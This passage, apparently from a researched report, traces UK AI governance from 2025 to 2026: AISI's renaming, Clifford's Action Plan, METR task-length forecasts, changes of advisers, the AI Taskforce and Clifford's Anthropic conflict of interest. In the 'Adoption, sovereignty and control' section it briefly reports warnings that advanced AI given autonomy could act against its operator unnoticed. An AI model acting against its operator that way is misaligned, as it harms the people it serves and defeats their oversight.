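Kyle's letter, sent ten days after Meyer's article came out, answers Meyer's second charge. The first is harder to settle because there is no direct evidence of Kyle's motive. Dropping bias and free speech from the brief would certainly have been welcome in Washington, and the British government had reason to care because it wanted American investment. But Kyle also told Parliament that AISI would examine models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin", which kept American companies under scrutiny.

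The complaint about bias has proved better founded. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed and turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called it a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Kyle could point to other work in his department, but he described it as help for developers and organisations adopting AI, which is different from having a government team with the skill and access to test the most advanced models for bias.

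Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, as a turn towards military uses of AI. She feared that superficial testing could make these systems look ready when they were not, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses, and testing whether a model can help with weapons does not mean using it in them.

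Her point about independence is stronger. AISI had carried out pre-release tests of Claude only a few months earlier, and now the government was exploring how to use Claude in public services. The Sovereign AI Unit, not AISI, handled the agreement, but both were part of the same department and answered to the same minister. A poor test result would have been awkward for a partnership he had publicly announced.

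AISI's later history supports the view that it moved closer to the security services. Its next interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. He returned to GCHQ in 2026, and AISI brought in new senior executives that August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

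Yet AISI did not shrink or lose the respect of its safety researchers. The June 2025 spending review funded it. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and its advisory board still included Bengio, who led the report behind Kyle's warning. When DSIT was abolished that year, AISI moved to the centre of government. The Star reported that other countries were beginning to treat it as a model.

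### Safety in the Action Plan

Some journalists saw the renaming as the second step in a retreat that had begun with Clifford's plan. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated TechCrunch's claim that the government's January document never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". TechRadar calls the document the Plan for Change, the name of Starmer's wider programme, but lists policies from the Action Plan. If it meant the Action Plan, the claim is wrong, because the text DSIT published uses the word "safety" about a dozen times, including in a section title.

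Clifford counted Britain's leadership on AI safety, through AISI, among the "crucial prerequisites" without which the plan's ambition would not be credible. He advised ministers to expand AISI's research into testing models, the foundations of AI safety and society's resilience. He also wanted them to increase its grants for outside researchers and promptly explain how they would regulate the most advanced models. He wrote that any such regulation should preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built.

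He argued that safety helps adoption, because good rules and reliable tests give companies the confidence to invest and the public a reason to trust what they are using. Kyle similarly wrote in his letter that Britain could not seize the opportunity of AI unless it dealt with the risks.

Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, made a fairer criticism. In The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*, she said that the plan put economic growth first and shifted attention away from the previous government's priorities of safety and regulation. The plan's text supports this. Eight recommendations come under the heading of regulation, safety and assurance, but only two are mainly about making AI safer. Most of the rest concern regulators. Clifford wanted them to encourage innovation and report every year on how they had done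 so.

Clifford suggested that, if regulators remained too cautious, the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could license trials of AI products that a sector's normal rules would not allow, and would take on liability for the risks. He thought investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much. He predicted that agents, AI systems that plan and act to achieve an objective, would arrive "very soon", but he did not discuss what might happen if one worked against its operator.

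### Adoption, sovereignty and control

Clifford did raise that danger after leaving government. Highfield reported that, at the discussion in Bradford in autumn 2025, Clifford said advanced AI could act against its operator's interests, especially when people gave it autonomy and access to sensitive information. Charlotte Deane, who runs one of Britain's research councils, said the answer to a robot apocalypse was to "pull the plug." That would help less with the problem Clifford described, because an operator has to notice what a system is doing before deciding to switch it off.

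He also recalled a focus group in which a man from Bradford asked why humans, Earth's apex predator, would build a new one. Clifford took such worries seriously, but his main message was that Britain was too slow to use AI. His remedy, which he called "muscular adoption", drew on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a historian of technology who studies how countries gain from inventions such as steam power and electricity. Clifford said governments tend to concentrate on research, but ambitious users can do more to shape how a technology develops.

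This was also his answer on sovereignty, which had been part of his job as adviser. For example, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could not run a hospital, but he thought AI might do so within a few years if British institutions worked closely with its developers and adapted it to their needs. Britain would then depend less on other countries because it would know how to use AI where mistakes are serious.

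The weakness of the argument is that a hospital can use an American model very well and still be in trouble if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service. Adoption gives a customer expertise and some bargaining power, but it can also make switching harder. Clifford partly met this objection in the BBC interview, where he defined AI sovereignty as having enough important domestic companies to give Britain three things:

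- a seat at the table when governments discuss how to govern AI;
- something to bargain with, including in talks with the United States;
- enough of the profits at home to help people who lose out.

Clifford did not think self-sufficiency was possible, even for the United States. He also did not want to stop Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Elon Musk from building advanced AI. He worried about the concentration of power in a few companies, and wanted governments to have the expertise to deal with them. On this view AISI and the Action Plan belong together, because AISI helps the state understand the technology and the plan gives Britain a stake in it. People who think the race between companies is the main danger will find this inadequate, because nothing in it slows the race.

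### The forecast of month-long tasks

In Bradford, Clifford also indicated how quickly he expected the problem of control to grow. He said AI could at that time complete two-hour software tasks about half the time, and that the length of the tasks it could handle was doubling every seven months. Six more doublings before the next election would bring that length to "a working month".

The figures came from METR, a Californian organisation that measures how long skilled people take over a task and then tests whether AI can do it. The two hours are therefore the time a person would need, and the AI may be much quicker. Clifford's starting point was sound, because GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes in August, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*.

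Six doublings turn two hours into 128, or 16 eight-hour days. That is just over three working weeks, so Clifford was rounding up. At seven months each, the doublings would take three and a half years and finish in spring 2029. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so his dates are consistent.

Clifford underestimated the rate of progress because he used the long-run average when recent progress was much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Over METR's full set of data, the doubling time was 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, which is close to the figure Clifford used. At the faster rate, AI would be able to complete 128-hour tasks around the end of 2027, and there would be time for about ten doublings before the election.

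The newest models fitted the faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, roughly double GPT-5's result three months earlier, though METR's margin of error ran from under two hours to more than 20. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times at Clifford's rate. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

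METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Most of the tasks behind its original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the revised set had few that the latest models could not do. Checking Clifford's prediction directly would require tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

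## Clifford's departure and who has advised the Prime Minister on AI since

Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July, about five months before his term was due to end, to spend more time with a sick family member. He kept his posts as chair of EF and ARIA and said he meant to spend his career "making AI go well for the UK and the world" (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*).

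Starmer had no successor ready. Maria Luciana, the Cambridge researcher who called Clifford the public face of British AI, told The Stack that his departure exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is". A government spokesperson said ministers would build on his work and "bolster AI expertise across government". The statement was vague, but the Treasury had funded the Action Plan a week before Clifford announced he was leaving, and DSIT's officials were staying.

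Several other people responsible for the plan changed jobs soon afterwards. By the autumn, Liz Kendall had replaced Peter Kyle, who commissioned the plan, as Technology Secretary, and Kanishka Narayan had become the minister responsible for AISI. Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, had been promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, Transformer reported.

### Jade Leung's appointment

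On 15 August 2025, two weeks after Clifford left, the government named Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser". Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and had spent most of her career working on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. She has a doctorate in the subject from Oxford and worked for almost three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. She joined OpenAI in 2021, became its governance lead, and left to join the British government in October 2023.

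| | Matt Clifford | Jade Leung |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Opportunities Adviser | AI adviser |
| In post | January to July 2025 | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| Remit | Help carry out the Action Plan, grow the AI sector, attract talent and deal with AI companies | Help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts |
| Reported to | Prime Minister and Technology Secretary | Prime Minister and Technology Secretary |
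| Employment | Unpaid direct ministerial appointment | Already worked for AISI, and split her time between it and Downing Street |

Leung's title dropped the word "Opportunities", and the remit changed to match. "Transformative AI" usually means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so preparing for it includes preparing for harm. Clifford was to advise ministers on driving forward the Action Plan and work closely with the AI Opportunities Unit, according to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), the official notice of Leung's job, does not mention the plan.

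Leung seems to have worked on it anyway. When she left the post, Narayan thanked her for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK" and for securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. But this tribute is weak evidence of what she did, since Clifford had recommended the zones and DSIT had named the first of them seven months before her appointment.

Leung's appointment avoided the main problem with Clifford's, because she came from a government laboratory rather than an investment company with stakes in hundreds of technology businesses. She was probably a salaried official. The notice did not set out her terms, but AISI was part of DSIT, and the Cabinet Office later described both her jobs as full-time.

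The arrangement had a drawback for AISI, which now had to share its chief technology officer with Downing Street, but it gave the Prime Minister an adviser who knew at first hand what the newest models could do. In May 2026 Leung told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

### The end of DSIT and the new AI Taskforce

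Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT as he formed his government. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), divides its work among three departments:

- the business department took science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST);
- the culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services;
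- the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.

AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a part of the Cabinet Office that also contains Downing Street. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026), but he does not have the status of a full cabinet minister (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

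The AI Taskforce followed on 24 July. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes its purpose as "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". It also leads on the use of AI across the public sector. The Cabinet Office offered the Vaccines Taskforce as a model, as Kyle had when he promised the Sovereign AI Unit. Lord Vallance, who chairs the AI Taskforce, had led the Vaccines Taskforce's work in 2020 as the government's chief scientific adviser. He had been science minister until the week of 24 July.

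The reporting lines are more complicated than Clifford's were. According to Markson's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026), Vallance reports directly to Burnham, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant. The Cabinet Office said Narayan would "lead" the Taskforce. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) used the same verb for Ilott, the Taskforce's senior official. Presumably Narayan makes the political decisions, Ilott runs the staff, and Vallance gives advice and backing without being a minister. If Vallance and Narayan disagree, each can take the argument to Burnham.

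Ilott provides continuity despite the change of advisers. He became responsible for AI opportunities and AISI in August 2025, according to his biography on DSIT's website, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He therefore took over the government's work on Clifford's plan just after Clifford left, and he now runs the unit directing AI strategy. He also knows Downing Street, where he was once the Prime Minister's deputy principal private secretary.

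Critics thought Burnham had scattered AI policy while claiming to centralise it. Ball reported that BIST would oversee AI adoption and emerging technologies, and that the culture department would take the government's AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools for public services. It was unclear how much of this Narayan would supervise day to day. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people working on technology policy would need to speak to three times as many people as before. Another consultant no longer expected to get any work done before September or October.

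DSIT was not an ideal department to run AI policy either. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress among its problems. Burnham's changes probably made it easier to get the Prime Minister's attention for AI, but they probably also made the Action Plan harder to deliver, at least for a time, because they broke up the department that had taken on most of its recommendations.

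### What an adviser and a unit can each do

As personal advisers with access to the Prime Minister, Clifford and Leung could tell him what they thought, warn him about a bad decision and speak to AI companies with his authority. A good adviser can do this quickly, without getting several departments to agree, but the advice takes effect only when someone else acts on it.

The Taskforce has officials who can write a strategy, check whether departments are following it and keep working when a senior person leaves. It also has a minister who must answer for it in Parliament. But the Cabinet Office did not announce a budget for it or a power to overrule other departments, which still control hospitals, schools, planning and electricity. AI policy also has many goals, some of which conflict, whereas the Vaccines Taskforce had a single urgent goal that almost everyone in government shared.

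The fact sheet describes the Taskforce as "supported by a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI". In January 2025 the adviser was the government's most prominent figure on AI, but by July 2026 the role was to assist a unit with its own chair, minister and director general.

Clifford's exit was a fair test of how much the Action Plan depended on him. The adviser's post was empty for only two weeks, and by January 2026 the government had named four more Growth Zones and counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. Luciana's fear that the plan was fragile did not come true, at least in that work continued. This doesn't show that Clifford was unimportant, because ministers had already accepted and funded his recommendations. Any damage from his absence would be in decisions ministers never made, which outsiders cannot see.

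### The search for a third adviser

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair, a title DSIT had once given Clifford, and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office said a new adviser would follow "in due course".

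In October Burnham was looking for an AI adviser to fill a gap in the Downing Street policy unit, the team that advises the Prime Minister on domestic policy. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report, said the adviser would help prepare for AI's effect on jobs, amid concern about junior work in professional services, particularly for new graduates. The adviser would also cover the most advanced AI and its use in public services. This was presumably Leung's old post with more emphasis on employment. Clifford's four tasks had not included protecting workers from AI.

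By early December there was no public sign that Burnham had filled the post, which had been empty for about two months. In that time, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could do significant harm. AISI wrote to him directly on 29 November. He then committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

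The letter shows that expert warnings could reach the Prime Minister without a personal adviser, which is an argument for having AISI at the centre of government. He could also turn to Vallance, Narayan, Ilott and, for some of the time, Leung. None of them had the job Leung had given up, as the person in Downing Street whose first duty was to advise the Prime Minister on AI. Ministers and officials have their own units to defend, and an adviser is useful partly because he or she can say that a unit's plan is wrong.

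### Clifford joins Anthropic

Clifford's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. He is managing director for international affairs and leads the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He reports to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy and global affairs team of 70. Clifford wrote that no single organisation should decide how AI affects the world, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say in how AI is built and used.

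He planned to remain chair of ARIA. As a customer, ARIA held commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

Officials had known of his plans since 31 July. They assessed whether he could manage the conflict and in August agreed safeguards with BIST's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he and ARIA would make sure that what he learned as chair did not help the company. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, Anthropic said ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within research programmes. The company also said he took no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it and could not see them.

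In a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, called the new job a "global lobbying role" and said that combining it with the ARIA chair created a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

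Her last question was about the weakness in the arrangement. Recusal works well when a conflict is limited to one contract, as with the licence. But much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and its chair helps to set the direction of the whole agency. Clifford could hardly have done the job if he had withdrawn from everything that might affect Anthropic, while withdrawing only from decisions that named the company would have left him with a say in research that could help or hurt it. His terms as adviser had the same gap between decisions about one company and policy for a whole industry.

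On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He wrote in his resignation letter that he did not want his work at Anthropic to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Both accounts can be true. The criticism very likely played a part, since he changed his mind two days after Onwurah wrote her letter, but no published document shows a minister telling him to go.

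Times Higher Education reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. The conflict that had led to his resignation would therefore continue for two months, under new safeguards.

### The government's reply to Parliament

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. The new safeguards were tighter than those the government had described for August:

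- ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnership while Clifford remained chair;
- Clifford had to withdraw from decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit";
- he could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile;
- he had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early;
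- ARIA had to report to BIST every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

The test of disproportionate benefit improves on the published terms of 2025 because it covers the ways a policy for a whole industry can favour one company, and it gives the chair a way to decide when to leave the room. He still has to judge what counts as disproportionate, though the fortnightly reports gave officials a chance to disagree.

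McDonald explained when officials learned of the job and what they did about it, but he described the original assessment only in general terms and did not answer the question about conflicts too serious for recusal. He said he was confident in the safeguards but also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how BIST handles conflicts of interest. Narayan was to reply separately to Onwurah's questions on AI safety.

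### What the rules required after he left Downing Street

The restrictions in Clifford's 2025 terms had almost certainly ended by the time he joined Anthropic. The last of them, which limited his work with EF, expired in early October 2025. Like anyone leaving such a post, he would still have had to keep government information confidential. The government's power over him in September 2026 came from a separate public office he still held, as chair of ARIA.

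Britain has rules on jobs after public office, the Business Appointment Rules, but they are written for former ministers and Crown servants, including civil servants and special advisers. They must ask for advice before taking most outside jobs in the two years after they leave. Two of Clifford's former colleagues did so before joining Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) to Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, covered a job in external affairs, and its *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak covered a post as senior adviser.

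The government closed that committee in October 2025 and passed its work on former officials to the Civil Service Commission. In February 2026 the commission set conditions on a former government chief digital officer who wanted to join the advisory board of an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission, *Advisory Board Member, UKAI*, 2026).

Clifford had not been a minister, civil servant or special adviser, so the rules do not appear to have covered his time in Downing Street. If they had, he would have needed to seek advice about joining Anthropic, because he did so 13 months after leaving and the requirement lasts two years. The length of any lobbying ban would have depended on whether he was treated as a former official or a former minister. Former officials often get a one-year ban on lobbying the government for their new employer, and his would have expired about a month before the job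 became public. Former ministers face a two-year ban, which would have kept him from lobbying British ministers until the end of July 2027.

That is a large difference for someone whose new job is dealing with governments. Rules on later jobs exist mainly to protect information and contacts, and Clifford had as much access to the Prime Minister on AI as many ministers did. The case for lighter rules is that an unpaid adviser who serves for six months gives up less and decides less than a minister, and that strict limits would put off people with careers to return to. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Writing in openDemocracy, Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's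 Sovereign AI Strategy* that British start-ups would now compete against the man meant to be their champion.

Brake's point is more serious, because Clifford had sat on the advisory board of AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. AI policy was changing so fast that much of what he knew in July 2025 would have been out of date by September 2026, but his contacts would still have been current. The Next Web found no evidence that he had acted improperly, and no one had alleged that he had. McDonald's safeguards applied only until 6 November, and his letter put no limits on Clifford's dealings with British ministers after that.
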